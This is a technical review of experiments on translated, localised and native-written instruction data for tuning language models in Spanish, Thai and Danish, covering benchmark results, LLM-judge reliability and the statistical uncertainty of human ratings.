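Few teams can collect thousands of native instructions, so it matters how much of the benefit they can get by adapting translated ones. The round-trip result suggests that improving the wording alone should raise exam scores only a little, and that changing the content should raise them more.

Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Asking*, tested those two changes separately. They collected real users' English requests and translated a different sample of 10,000 into each of 12 European languages, including Spanish. Google's Gemma 3 27B rewrote the translations to sound natural, then made two further versions of the result, one adapted to the local culture and one more difficult. Gemma also answered every version in the target language. The researchers then tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere on each set, with the same additional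 data each time. The table shows averages across languages. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred each model's answers to those of the model trained on plain translations, on a set of difficult open-ended requests.

| Requests | Global MMLU | INCLUDE | Mathematics | Preferred to translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 52.5 | 47.0 | 56.2 | |
| Natural wording | 53.1 | 46.9 | 56.5 | 57.7% |
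| Cultural adaptation | 57.9 | 50.8 | 66.0 | 65.7% |
| Greater difficulty | 54.5 | 51.2 | 65.1 | 61.8% |
| Half cultural, half difficult | 57.2 | 51.8 | 67.3 | 67.7% |

Natural wording barely changed the exam scores but improved open answers, as expected from the round-trip result. Cultural adaptation raised both exam scores by 4 to 5 points, but it also raised mathematics scores by almost 10, which better local references can't explain. On INCLUDE, which draws on local exams, making the requests harder raised scores just as much as making them local. Some of the gain must therefore come from changes unrelated to culture, such as clearer or more demanding requests that led Gemma to write better answers.

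On a split of Global MMLU, the culturally adapted data raised scores by 7 points on culture-sensitive questions and by 2 points on neutral ones, so the effect specific to culture would be about 5 points. But the split exists only for English, German and Spanish, with 200 questions of each kind, so the margin of error is large. The culture-sensitive questions are also mostly about the West in general, so a Spanish model that improves on them hasn't necessarily learned more about Spain.

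The culturally adapted rewrites were sometimes not very local. One English user asked whether someone in the UK can combine a permanent job with a part-time one. The Spanish version is still about the UK and adds no Spanish cultural content, but it replaces the permanent job with a full-time one, which changes the meaning of the question.

### Revisions by language experts

*MIDB* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) began with 23 language experts at Huawei, who corrected machine translations of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 English instructions generated by GPT-3.5. They produced about 36,800 revised records in 16 languages, including Spanish and Russian. Of the revisions, 52.7% concerned localisation, 24.4% fixed translation errors and 22.9% improved the content. In one Japanese record, the instruction asked for three common punctuation marks and the answer listed English ones, which an expert replaced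 with Japanese ones.

The researchers then trained a model, also named MIDB, to imitate the experts. They used only the 720 most heavily edited records in each language, because lighter edits mostly concerned grammar and layout. MIDB revised the entire translated Alpaca set, and the team tuned Llama 3 8B on the data before and after revision. On BLEnD, the test of everyday local knowledge, every language improved:

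| Language | Before revision | After revision | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 15.0 | 16.9 | 1.8 |
| Greek | 18.7 | 22.0 | 3.3 |
| Spanish | 25.0 | 28.5 | 3.5 |
| Indonesian | 20.6 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| Korean | 18.5 | 24.2 | 5.7 |

Liu and colleagues accurately report these gains as 12% to 31% of the starting scores, but the best model still answered fewer than three questions in ten correctly.

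In blind comparisons, human raters also preferred the revised version in all six languages they examined. For Russian, on one set of general requests, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 68 percentage points. The raters praised its detail, structure and readability, which mainly concern answer quality.

The experiment can't show how much of the BLEnD gain came from localisation, because the same revisions also corrected mistakes and made answers fuller. A version with only the translation errors fixed would have helped to separate these effects.

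### Translation that breaks the task

Translation makes some records wrong, not just unnatural. *EUROALPACA* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) gives the example of a request for a five-letter word that begins with "d" and ends with "s". The English answer is "dress", but the Spanish translation, "vestido", has seven letters, begins with "v" and ends with "o". Training on such a record teaches the model to ignore the request. A correct Spanish record would answer with a word such as "dosis".

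The researchers used Gemma 4 31B to sort 51,760 cleaned Alpaca records by how safely they could be translated. Ordinary translation was safe for 54.0% of them. Another 24.6% contained a part that had to stay unchanged, such as computer code, and 21.4% needed a new version in the target language. For each of 50 European languages and regional varieties, Gemma rewrote that last group and then checked and corrected the whole set.

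The team trained four small instruct models from vendors on either plain translations or the repaired data, EuroAlpaca. European-IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words. The models averaged 30.9% before further training, 21.7% after training on plain translations and 34.9% after training on EuroAlpaca. EuroAlpaca beat plain translation for every model in every language. The drop after training on plain translations is recent support for the 2024 Chinese results, where translated instructions also made models worse rather than only helping them less.

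Part of the improvement probably comes from Gemma's general corrections, since a much weaker system produced the plain translations. An earlier version of the data, with the broken tasks repaired but without the final check, scored 31.2%, so the repairs account for most of the recovery and the check for the rest.

EuroAlpaca localises tasks more than culture. Errors in English grammar or spelling prompted 42.3% of the rewrites, constraints on letters or characters 21.4%, and idioms and proverbs 3.7%. One of the finished Spanish records still includes a question about whether the Supreme Court is the highest court in the US. Sant and colleagues did not test cultural knowledge, so their results concern answer quality, mainly whether a model does what the user asked.

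### The case for and against localised instructions

The best argument for localisation is that plain translation can do harm, much of which takes little work to prevent. MIDB's experts spent about 485 working days on their 36,800 records, or roughly 76 records per person per day. Once trained, the model could revise hundreds of thousands more. Localisation also preserves the variety of tasks in a large English set, which a small group of native authors may struggle to match. Human reviewers can adapt the translations too, as they did for the Arabic set CIDAR.

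The main weakness of a localised set is that its subjects still come from the original. An editor can change Thanksgiving to Christmas, but won't find a question about a dugnad, because no English author wrote one. If a language model does the rewriting, it can add only local facts it has already learned. The base model has often learned the same facts, so training on them may help it recall local knowledge without adding much. Sant and colleagues warn that their method depends on Gemma's proficiency in smaller languages such as Friulian and Latgalian, which also have the fewest people available to check the results.

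More adaptation isn't always better. People in Spain ask about jobs in the UK, and a model trained on instructions with every foreign reference replaced would be badly prepared for those questions.

A team can also translate only the requests and have a capable model write the answers directly in the target language. Bactrian-X, an older instruction set made this way, did slightly better than EuroAlpaca on checkable instructions in the 20 languages they share (40.1% against 38.5%). *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) compares this method with answering existing requests in the target language and with inventing both requests and answers. When Gemma 3 27B wrote the data, inventing both worked best in German. In Arabic, answering existing requests worked best and translating requests came second. The paper's score combines data quality with results in chat, mathematics and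 cultural knowledge, so it doesn't isolate the effect on culture.

None of these localisation experiments included a model tuned on native instructions. They show that adapted data usually beats plain translation, but not how close it comes to matching native data. A team that wants to find this out for its own language would also have to train a model on native instructions, using the same number of records. A Thai experiment kept the number fixed in this way when it added human-written instructions.

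## Thai: adding human-written instructions at equal data size

The Spanish, Russian and Chinese experiment compared fully native sets with fully translated ones. Many teams already have translated data, though, and want to know whether replacing some of it would help. *WangchanThaiInstruct* (Limkonchotiwat, Tuchinda and colleagues, 2025) tested this for Thai by replacing half of a translated set with records written by Thai speakers.

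Their dataset contains 35,014 pairs of requests and answers, 28,098 for training and 6,916 for testing. The researchers collected 27,351 documents on law, finance, medicine and retail from 86 Thai websites, most of them run by government agencies and listed companies. Each annotator received a document and one of seven task types, such as open questions, multiple choice or summarisation, and wrote a matching request and answer. All annotators were native speakers who had passed an exam covering the seven tasks.

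The records then went through three checks. The annotators rechecked a 10% sample. Specialists working in law, medicine and finance reviewed every record and sent back the faulty ones until they could accept the whole set. Finally, AI researchers wrote format guidelines for each task, and a separate group of annotators applied them. Most responses give the answer first and then an explanation. For example, the response to a multiple-choice question about a data breach at a Thai grocery company is option B, followed by the reasons each of the other options is wrong.

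The specialists also tagged records with content specific to Thailand, such as questions about Thai stocks, medicine or law. "Cultural" therefore has a narrow meaning here. Law supplies 64% of the training records and 68% of the test set, and one tagged question is about permits for extending a balcony. The dataset was not designed to cover festivals, food or how to begin an e-mail.

### Thai-specific questions before tuning

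The researchers first tested seven existing instruct models, using GPT-4.1 to judge each answer against the reference. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the strongest model and one of the weakest.

| Task | Gemini 2.0, Thai-specific | Gemini 2.0, general | Llama 3.1 8B, Thai-specific | Llama 3.1 8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 62.13 | 78.53 | 15.81 | 31.24 |
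| Classification | 71.50 | 84.38 | 34.30 | 57.99 |
| Multiple choice | 62.70 | 69.79 | 40.87 | 50.13 |
| Questions about a supplied passage | 96.18 | 97.51 | 79.86 | 79.70 |

On open questions, both models scored about 16 points lower when the content was specific to Thailand. The gap almost vanished when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The models could evidently read Thai text on Thai subjects but didn't know the facts.

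Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of law, since questions about Thai law are Thai-specific almost by definition. Gemini 2.0 got 72.35% right on legal questions and about 80% or more in each of the other three fields. The paper doesn't compare Thai-specific and general questions within one field. The results are also from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the gap may be smaller today.

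### Replacing half of a translated set

The tuning experiment used three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and SEA-LION v2 8B, which AI Singapore developed for Southeast Asian languages. The translated data came from Thai versions of Alpaca and of Dolly, a set of 15,000 English instructions written by Databricks employees. The researchers trained one version of each model on 10,000 Alpaca records and another on 5,000 of those records plus 5,000 Thai-written ones. They repeated this comparison at totals of 20,000 and 30,000 records with Alpaca, and at 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 with Dolly.

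That makes six pairs of models for each base model. Every pair has seven scores, three of them from WangchanThaiInstruct's own test (accuracy, fluency and quality of reasoning), which gives 42 comparisons. Limkonchotiwat and colleagues report that the half-Thai mixture won 31 of the 42 for Llama, 41 for Gemma and 28 for SEA-LION. A recount of their published scores confirms the last two but gives 29 for Llama. The recount also shows where the wins came from:

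| Test | Llama | Gemma | SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|
| WangchanThaiInstruct's own test | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Thai MT-Bench (open-ended conversation) | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Language understanding | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Translation | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Summaries and short answers | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Total | 29 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 28 of 42 |

Models trained with the Thai-written data did better in every comparison on that dataset's own test. On outside tests, they did better in 23 of 24 comparisons for Gemma but only 21 of 48 for the other two models combined. These counts don't show the size of each win, and one of Llama's was a translation score of 1.36 against 1.35.

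SEA-LION's losses on short answers are large. On questions about Thai Wikipedia articles, the model tuned on 10,000 Dolly records scored 55.86, and the half-Thai version scored 32.38. These are ROUGE-L scores, which measure how closely an answer matches the wording of a short reference and so penalise extra text. A model that has learned to explain its answers would lose points even if the answers were right, and some users might prefer the longer answers.

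Accuracy on the dataset's own test varied with the amount of data. These are the Alpaca runs:

| Total records | Llama, translated | Llama, half Thai | Gemma, translated | Gemma, half Thai | SEA-LION, translated | SEA-LION, half Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28.39 | 39.84 | 46.62 | 54.24 | 48.88 | 52.84 |
| 20,000 | 22.32 | 42.31 | 38.07 | 55.33 | 49.32 | 53.93 |
| 30,000 | 21.83 | 42.16 | 32.71 | 56.67 | 49.66 | 53.94 |

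Going from 5,000 to 15,000 Thai-written records added only 1 to 2.5 points. Gemma's advantage over the comparison model still grew from 8 to 24 points, mainly because more translated data made the comparison model worse. The extra translations did not hurt SEA-LION, the regional model, and its advantage stayed between 4 and 5 points. Most of the benefit came from the first 5,000 Thai records, as one would expect if the models were learning a style of answering rather than facts, which should have kept accumulating as the number of records tripled.

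### Full-data runs

The researchers also added all of the roughly 28,000 Thai training records to the complete translated sets. These runs used more data than the translated sets alone, which may account for some of the gains. Adding the Thai records to Alpaca raised Llama's accuracy on the Thai dataset's own test from 26.28% to 43.38%, and its Thai MT-Bench score from 3.04 to 3.43 out of 10. The MT-Bench gain may be smaller than reported, because averaging the eight category scores gives the reported 3.04 for the model without the Thai records but 3.17 for the model with them.

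Across the three base models, adding human-written instructions raised scores in 31 of 42 comparisons. Scores rose in all 18 comparisons on the added dataset's own test and in 13 of 24 on other tests. Some of the other scores fell. Gemma tuned on Dolly dropped from 4.10 to 3.86 on Thai MT-Bench, and SEA-LION tuned on Dolly dropped from 46.14% to 43.93% on language understanding and from 35.37 to 16.09 on summaries and short answers.

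One row in the main results is wrong. Llama and Gemma have the same three scores on the dataset's own test after training on Dolly alone, including an accuracy of 40.34%. The size-matched results list the same Llama model at 22.21%, so somebody probably copied Gemma's scores into Llama's row. The error understates the gain from the Thai data, which raised Llama's accuracy by 21 points, not 3. The size-matched runs probably contain a second copying error, because two different Llama models have identical scores on all six language-understanding tests.

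The starting points in these comparisons were low. Meta's instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, with no training on the Thai records, scored from 40.55% on law to 59.01% on retail. Since law makes up most of the test, the instruct version's overall accuracy was probably close to the tuned model's 43.38%. Training on the Thai data gave much better results than training on translated Alpaca, but not clearly better than Meta's own training, which used secret data.

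### Whether the gain is cultural

Limkonchotiwat and colleagues wanted to measure how much native Thai data improves "culturally and professionally specific understanding". They scored Thai-specific and general questions separately for the untuned models but not for the tuned ones. The published scores therefore don't allow the difference-of-gains calculation, and a 17-point gain could be equally large on both kinds of question.

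The dataset's own test also favours models trained on its records. No document appears in both the training and test data, but the two share websites, annotators, fields and answer format. The format affects the scores because the judge compares each explanation with a reference written in the same style, and a multiple-choice answer counts as correct only if the reasoning is also right. The translated records differ in subject and review as well as origin, since they cover general subjects and no lawyers or doctors reviewed them.

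The best outside evidence on knowledge is ThaiExam, a set of multiple-choice questions from Thai national and licensing exams and one of the six language-understanding tests. In the size-matched runs, replacing half of the translated data raised Llama's score in all six comparisons, by an average of 4 points. Gemma's results were mixed, with an average gain of less than a point. SEA-LION's score fell in all six, by an average of 2 points. If the Thai records had taught new facts of the kind these exams test, all three models should have improved. But many of the questions have little to do with Thai culture, so this is only a rough check.

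An earlier study from the same research group did separate the two kinds of question. In *Seed-Free Synthetic Data Generation Framework for Instruction-Tuning LLMs*, Pengpun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 3 8B on five synthetic sets of 5,000 records each and tested it on an earlier release of WangchanThaiInstruct. The sets differed in whether they had fluent Thai, a wide range of topics and Thai cultural content. The scores measure how close an answer's meaning is to that of the reference. The table shows the gains over a set with none of the three properties, and the last column gives the difference between the gains.

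| Property of the training set | Gain on Thai-specific questions | Gain on general questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Thai only | 11.4 | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| Wide range of topics only | 2.3 | −1.4 | 3.7 |
| Thai content only | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| All three | 23.6 | 22.3 | 1.3 |

Training on Thai content had no greater effect on the Thai-specific questions, relative to the general ones, than training on fluent or varied text without Thai content. This is weak evidence against a cultural effect, because a single wrong fact in a long answer barely changes the score, and because the researchers deliberately made the language of the "Thai content only" set worse by paraphrasing and machine-translating it.

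*Typhoon-S* (Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai, 2026) reused the requests from WangchanThaiInstruct, together with other Thai requests, but had a large Qwen3 model write new answers. It tuned a model on 300,000 English records with and without 40,000 of the resulting Thai records. Leaving out the Thai records lowered the Thai MT-Bench score from 5.67 to 4.36, and accuracy in following Thai instructions from 73.35% to 57.44%. But on OpenThaiEval, a test written in Thai that includes exam questions and regional knowledge, the model without Thai records scored slightly higher (62.13% against 61.28%). In a later stage, which trained the model to imitate a stronger one, including Thai records raised the OpenThaiEval score by about 2 points. The instruction-tuning results suggest that Thai records mainly taught the model to respond well in Thai.

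Another team could run the missing comparison without training any models. Hugging Face's *WangchanThaiInstruct* page offers the dataset and a matched pair of Gemma models, one tuned on 10,000 Alpaca records and the other on the half-Thai mixture. The team could score both models on Thai-specific and general questions.

### How well the judge agrees with Thai readers

All the scores on the dataset's own test depend on GPT-4.1. To check it, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues had three annotators rank models' outputs on 1,200 examples from worst to best, and compared the rankings with the judge's ratings using Kendall's tau. This statistic looks at every pair of answers to the same request. If the judge and the annotator put the pair in the same order, the pair is concordant; if they put it in opposite orders, it is discordant. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, and no ties,

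$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite rankings. Four answers make six pairs, so a judge that ordered four pairs correctly and two incorrectly would score $(4-2)/6 = 0.33$. GPT-4.1 scored 0.126 against the annotators' average. Without ties, that would mean agreeing on about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The percentage is approximate because the researchers' version of the measure adjusts for ties. Gemini 2.5 did equally well and Claude Sonnet 3.7 slightly worse, while the word-matching measures BLEU and ROUGE-L were close to zero.

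The researchers also compared the outputs that the judge, GPT-4.1, ranked highest with those the annotators ranked highest. The top output was the same 48.7% of the time, and 80.3% of GPT-4.1's top three were also in the annotators' top three. The researchers conclude that the judge "reliably identifies the best-performing models", which is too strong, since its top choice differed from the annotators' more than half the time. The top-three figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state how many outputs the annotators ranked. Random choices would average 75% with four outputs but 43% with seven, in which case 80.3% would be impressive.

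A noisy judge can still compare two models fairly over thousands of questions if its errors are random. But a larger test doesn't remove a consistent preference, such as one for answers laid out like the reference.

The accuracy scores are probably more reliable than the ratings for fluency and reasoning. *WangchanLion and WangchanX MRC Eval* (Phatthiyaphaibun, Nonesung and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with five Thai annotators on the same yes-or-no questions about 300 model answers. On whether an answer was correct, GPT-4 closely matched the annotators' majority vote, with an F1 score of 96.5 out of 100. F1 combines the share of GPT-4's "yes" verdicts that were right with the share of the annotators' "yes" verdicts that it matched. On whether the answer included helpful extra information, F1 was only 63.8. But these were mostly short answers about a supplied passage, which are easier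 to check than a long explanation of Thai law.

Human experts may disagree as well. The tau between GPT-4.1 and individual annotators ranged from 0.011 to 0.127, and the researchers don't report how well the annotators agreed with each other. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 LLM judges marked the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Agreement among the three examiners was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and 0.75 on ten of the answers.

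The examiners disagreed on the other five answers, all to one question. The marking rules don't cover answers that reach the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none consistently matched the stricter examiner. The sample is only 15 answers, but it shows that LLM judges can agree closely with one another and still leave out a view that a qualified Thai expert holds, which matters for a dataset that is two-thirds law.

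### SiamGPT: translated conversations and Thai spelling rules

Translated and synthetic data could be a cheaper option for a team that can't afford 28,000 native records. *SiamGPT* (Pairatsuppawat, Tachaapornchai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Thai model, released in December 2025, that was built almost entirely without native instructions. Its developers started from the vendor's instruct model, Qwen3-32B, and used Gemma 3 27B to translate 141,000 English conversations into Thai. They added about 180,000 synthetic records whose answers a program could check against explicit rules. They generated these records from 36 English seed instructions and 39 Thai ones, which they wrote by hand to cover matters such as vowel placement and the choice of consonants or word forms.

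| Test | Qwen3-32B | SiamGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation over several turns | 57.94 | 75.81 |
| Following instructions | 75.47 | 83.00 |
| Keeping to Thai script | 87.70 | 90.40 |
| ThaiExam | 61.40 | 63.00 |

The large gains are in conversation and following instructions, and the smallest is on ThaiExam, the only one of these tests that measures knowledge of Thailand. Pairatsuppawat and colleagues expected this because they aimed for stable output rather than more facts. For their next version, they plan to add native conversations and knowledge of Thai history, national holidays, the anthem and the provinces.

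SiamGPT was weaker at translation and summarisation, scoring 42.06 against 56.70 for Typhoon 2.5, another Thai model built on Qwen3. Pairatsuppawat and colleagues suspect that translationese in the training data is part of the cause. This is plausible, but they don't report Qwen3-32B's score on that test, so the weakness may have been there before tuning.

SiamGPT shows that translated conversations and a few dozen Thai rules can make a model much better at holding a conversation in Thai. It has no comparison model trained on native records, so it can't show what those records would have added. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, also scored the conversations. Neither SiamGPT nor WangchanThaiInstruct reports how Thai speakers rated its tuned models, although Pairatsuppawat and colleagues recommend such tests.

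## Danish: native speakers judge three versions of one model

The main Danish study used human judges, whereas the Thai studies relied on LLM judges for most of their results. In *DAKULTUR*, Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 63 Danish speakers to write prompts that require an understanding of Danish culture, and then to accept or reject three models' answers. All three models started from the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's models handle Danish culture. The differences between the scores are more useful, because they show which stage of training helped.

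### How the study worked

Participants typed each prompt into a web page, which sent it to all three models. The answers appeared in random order without the models' names, and the participant gave each one a thumbs up or thumbs down, with an optional comment. The 1,038 judged responses therefore come from 346 prompts, or about five and a half per person.

Five other Danish speakers checked whether the prompts depended on a Danish context, and 94% of the prompts did. They also sorted the prompts by topic. One participant asked whether herring can go on French bread, another asked how to ask a manager for a raise, and another asked what people do when a friend is single at 25 (the custom is to cover the friend in cinnamon).

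Most prompts asked about culture directly. Few put the model in a situation where it had to apply a norm, and participants mostly avoided political and moral controversy. The study therefore mainly tests cultural knowledge, including knowledge of norms. It provides much less evidence about whether a model follows Danish norms in its own writing, for example when it drafts an e-mail.

The study doesn't cover conversation either. In trials, people tended to open with something like "Hello! Could you tell me about...?", and the models often replied "Yes, I can" and stopped. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues rewrote the guidelines to ask for one question or task at a time.

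Only the person who wrote a prompt judged the answers to it, so the study can't show how often two Danes would have disagreed. In an example from the study's interface, the question is how to get around Copenhagen most easily, and one answer is to have a bike. The comment beneath it reads "not possible for everyone", but another Dane might have accepted the answer.

### Three training pipelines

The three models went through these stages:

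1. **Base plus translated instructions.** The researchers tuned the Llama 2 base model on instructions translated into Danish.
2. **Chat plus translated instructions.** They did the same with Llama 2 Chat, the vendor's instruct model.
3. **SnakModel.** The base model first went through continued pre-training on 13.6 billion words of Danish text, and then trained on translated instructions.

SnakModel's instruction set contains about 3.7 million pairs, nearly fifty times as many as the Polish PLLuM set. The table shows how often participants accepted each model's answers and its scores on three automatic tests. The proverb test asks for the meanings of Danish sayings, the citizenship test uses questions from the exam for Danish citizenship applicants, and the question-answering test is translated from English.

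| Model | Proverbs | Citizenship tests | Question answering | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 38.6 | 57.7 | 63.5 | not judged |
| Base plus translated instructions | 49.1 | 58.5 | 64.4 | 13.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 46.7 | 55.2 | 61.3 | not judged |
| Chat plus translated instructions | 57.3 | 55.6 | 62.5 | 15.0% |
| SnakModel | 71.1 | 71.9 | 64.7 | 42.4% |

Participants accepted SnakModel's answers about three times as often as the other two versions' answers, but still rejected more than half of SnakModel's. The cleanest comparison is between SnakModel and the base model with translated instructions, since SnakModel's only extra stage was training on Danish text. SnakModel scored 22 points higher on proverbs and 13 higher on citizenship questions, and its acceptance rate was 28 points higher.

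SnakModel gained less than 4 points on five of the six general language tests, including 0.3 on the translated question-answering test. On the sixth, in which the model judges whether Danish sentences are grammatical, it gained almost 17. A developer who had relied on the translated test alone would have concluded that training on billions of words of Danish made almost no difference.

### What "native-speaker data" means here

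The abstract attributes the higher acceptance rates to training on "native-speaker data", meaning the text SnakModel was trained on before instruction tuning. The phrase could be misread as instructions written by native speakers, but all three models were trained on translated instructions and none on native ones. The paper's conclusion is more precise and credits "language modeling training using native data".

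A full test of native instructions would need at least four models, two with continued pre-training and two without. In each pair, one model would be tuned on translated instructions and the other on native ones. DaKultur includes only the two tuned on translated instructions, plus the chat version. It shows that translated instructions left a large gap in cultural knowledge and that continued pre-training on Danish text closed part of it. It leaves open whether native instructions would have closed the same gap or added anything after that pre-training.

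The study didn't train any model on the same amount of translated Danish text, so part of SnakModel's gain may come from training on more Danish rather than from the text being native. The Norwegian pre-training comparison in *MultiSynt/MT* did include such a control, and native text gave better results there on idioms and local quiz questions. The same seems likely for Danish, but the Danish study can't confirm it.

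The translated instructions made the models reply in Danish, even to English prompts. Without them, both Llama 2 models replied in English when free to choose the wording. Participants almost never rejected an answer for its language. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report that the usual reason was wrong or incomplete content, but give no exact count. So translated instructions were enough to produce acceptable Danish sentences, but many of those sentences were wrong about Denmark.

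They also raised proverb scores by more than 10 points on both starting models, while citizenship scores rose by less than one. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that translated data adds little cultural knowledge, which fits the citizenship results better than the proverb results. The difference may arise because a model that reads Danish better can work out some proverbs from their wording, but not the rules of the Danish parliament.

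Meta's own post-training, by contrast, made hardly any difference to the human ratings. The chat version scored 1.1 points higher than the base version, a difference of about four answers.

### How certain the difference is

The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way for SnakModel's 42.4% on 346 prompts, and just under 4 for the other two rates. It assumes that the judgements are independent, but they are not. One participant may reject nearly everything while another accepts any answer that sounds plausible, and people return to subjects they know. A sixth judgement from the same person therefore adds less information than a first judgement from someone new.

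A standard correction multiplies the margin by

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts per person and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's judgements of a model are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (identical). With $m = 5.5$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.2, SnakModel's margin of error grows from about 5 points to 7. If $\rho$ were 1, the study would in effect have only 63 judgements per model, and the margin would be about 12 points. Uneven participation would widen these margins further, because a few very active people would then strongly influence the result.

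The main finding holds even with $\rho$ at 1. The margin on the difference between SnakModel and the chat version would then be about 15 points, and the observed difference is 27. The order of the other two models is uncertain, because the 1.1-point difference between them is well within the margin under any assumption.

### Topics

Food and traditions were the most popular topics, and SnakModel's acceptance rate on them was more than ten times that of the other models. When the lower rate is close to zero, a few answers can change such a ratio a lot. For example, if participants accepted 20 of SnakModel's answers to 40 food prompts and 2 of another model's, one more accepted answer for the weaker model would cut the ratio from 10 to less than 7.

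SnakModel improved on every topic, but more on lifestyle and norms than on trivia, geography and politics. Continued pre-training trains a model to predict text, which favours material that recurs. Customs come up often in ordinary text, in slightly different words each time, whereas the year in which Southern Jutland was reunited with Denmark comes up much less often.

Another possible explanation is that a model that has become better informed in general may satisfy a judge more easily on questions with many acceptable answers, such as what to bring to a Danish beach, than on questions with only one, such as the year something happened. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and its samples are small. The 346 prompts are spread over twelve topics and a category for everything else, or about 27 per topic. With that many prompts, an acceptance rate of 42% has a margin of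 error of nearly 19 points.

The direction of the result still matters for teams planning to commission native instructions, because one argument for them is that unwritten rules are hard to learn any other way. In Danish, ordinary text apparently contained much of what a model needed to answer questions about those rules.

### Age, region and gender

Participants under 30, those who grew up in the capital region, and men each accepted slightly more answers than others did. Women asked more often about food, lifestyle, education and norms, and men about politics, trivia and geography, so the difference between men and women may partly reflect what they asked about.

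These differences are too small for the study to establish. If the participants split evenly into two groups, each group would have about 170 prompts, and the margin of error on the difference between their acceptance rates for SnakModel would be about 10 percentage points before any correction for repeated judgements by the same person. That correction matters especially here because age and region vary by person, and each group would contain only about 30 people.

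The sample is also narrow. The researchers advertised mainly at universities and other places of higher education. The capital region was over-represented, parts of Jutland and Southern Denmark were under-represented, and hardly anyone was under 20 or over 70. A model trained on Danish web text may suit young, educated people in Copenhagen better than retired farmers in Jutland, but this study included too few people like the farmers to show it.

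### Objections to the tests

Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) question in *Daisy* whether these prompts measure cultural knowledge at all. They argue that asking for a plan for a day in Copenhagen is a request for recommendations, that asking whether people may pick mushrooms in the forest tests practical or legal knowledge, and that asking what Danish families are like invites stereotypes. A good answer to the last question might explain how much families differ, but some participants would accept that answer and others would reject it as evasive.

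This matters more for interpreting the 42% acceptance rate than for comparing the three models, since they all answered the same prompts. Danish users who ask about picking mushrooms probably want a useful answer whether or not it counts as culture.

Their criticism of the citizenship test is more serious for the results. The questions and answer key circulate widely online, so a model may have been trained on them. Nielsen and colleagues make this point about language models in general, but it applies especially to SnakModel, the only one of the three trained on billions of extra words of Danish. Some of its 13-point gain could come from memorised answers, and lists of proverbs with explanations could have had a similar effect. This problem is less likely to affect the human judgements because participants wrote their own prompts.

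Daisy has 741 questions about works in the Danish Culture Canon, an official 2006 list covering architecture, film, music, literature and other arts. Gemma 3 27B wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and a native speaker with a background in anthropology checked them. The questions include who designed the Panton chair (Verner Panton) and who composed the *Telegraph Galop* (Hans Christian Lumbye). The best of five models, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much the words in its answers overlapped with those in the reference answers.

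Nielsen and colleagues consider it almost certain that all five models were trained on Danish Wikipedia. If so, the low scores show that training on a fact isn't enough for a model to recall it, especially when Danish is a tiny share of the training data. Continued pre-training makes that share much larger, which may be why it helped SnakModel. But SnakModel wasn't among the five models, so its gains may not extend to the works in the canon.

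### Danish instruction data in 2026

*Synthetic Instruction Generation for Low-Resource Nordic Languages* (Stenlund, Simonsen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of whether it matters that people wrote the training requests. The team tuned a small base model in Danish, Swedish, Norwegian and Icelandic, with one version in each language trained on requests written by people and another on requests written by a language model. Native speakers rated the two versions about equally in the larger languages, but the version trained on model-written requests was much worse in Icelandic.

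Language models wrote the answers in both cases. Instruction tuning normally computes the loss only on the answers, so the people who wrote the requests could influence the model only through what they asked. The result suggests that a team can save money on Danish requests if its goal is general answer quality. It doesn't show what would happen if Danes also wrote the answers, which would supply most of the local knowledge and phrasing.

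In Danish, human-written prompts may not differ much from synthetic ones. Simonsen, Stenlund and colleagues (2026), in *Reformulate and Create, Don't Translate*, had native speakers adapt English prompts or write new ones, which produced 6,950 prompts in seven Germanic languages. In a blind comparison, the human-reformulated prompts were more natural and easier to understand than synthetic ones, by a large margin in Icelandic and Faroese and a smaller one in Danish. The comparison didn't measure the prompts' effect on a model.

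*Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) instead turns native text into instruction data. The model has 1.78 billion weights and was trained from scratch on requests and answers. About a quarter of this material is in Danish. In some tasks, the request contains a Danish passage with words missing, errors added or paragraphs shuffled, and the answer is the original text. The model is therefore trained to produce existing Danish sentences, even though no one wrote them as answers. Other tasks come from encyclopaedia articles and book reviews, and the researchers also translated a large English instruction set.

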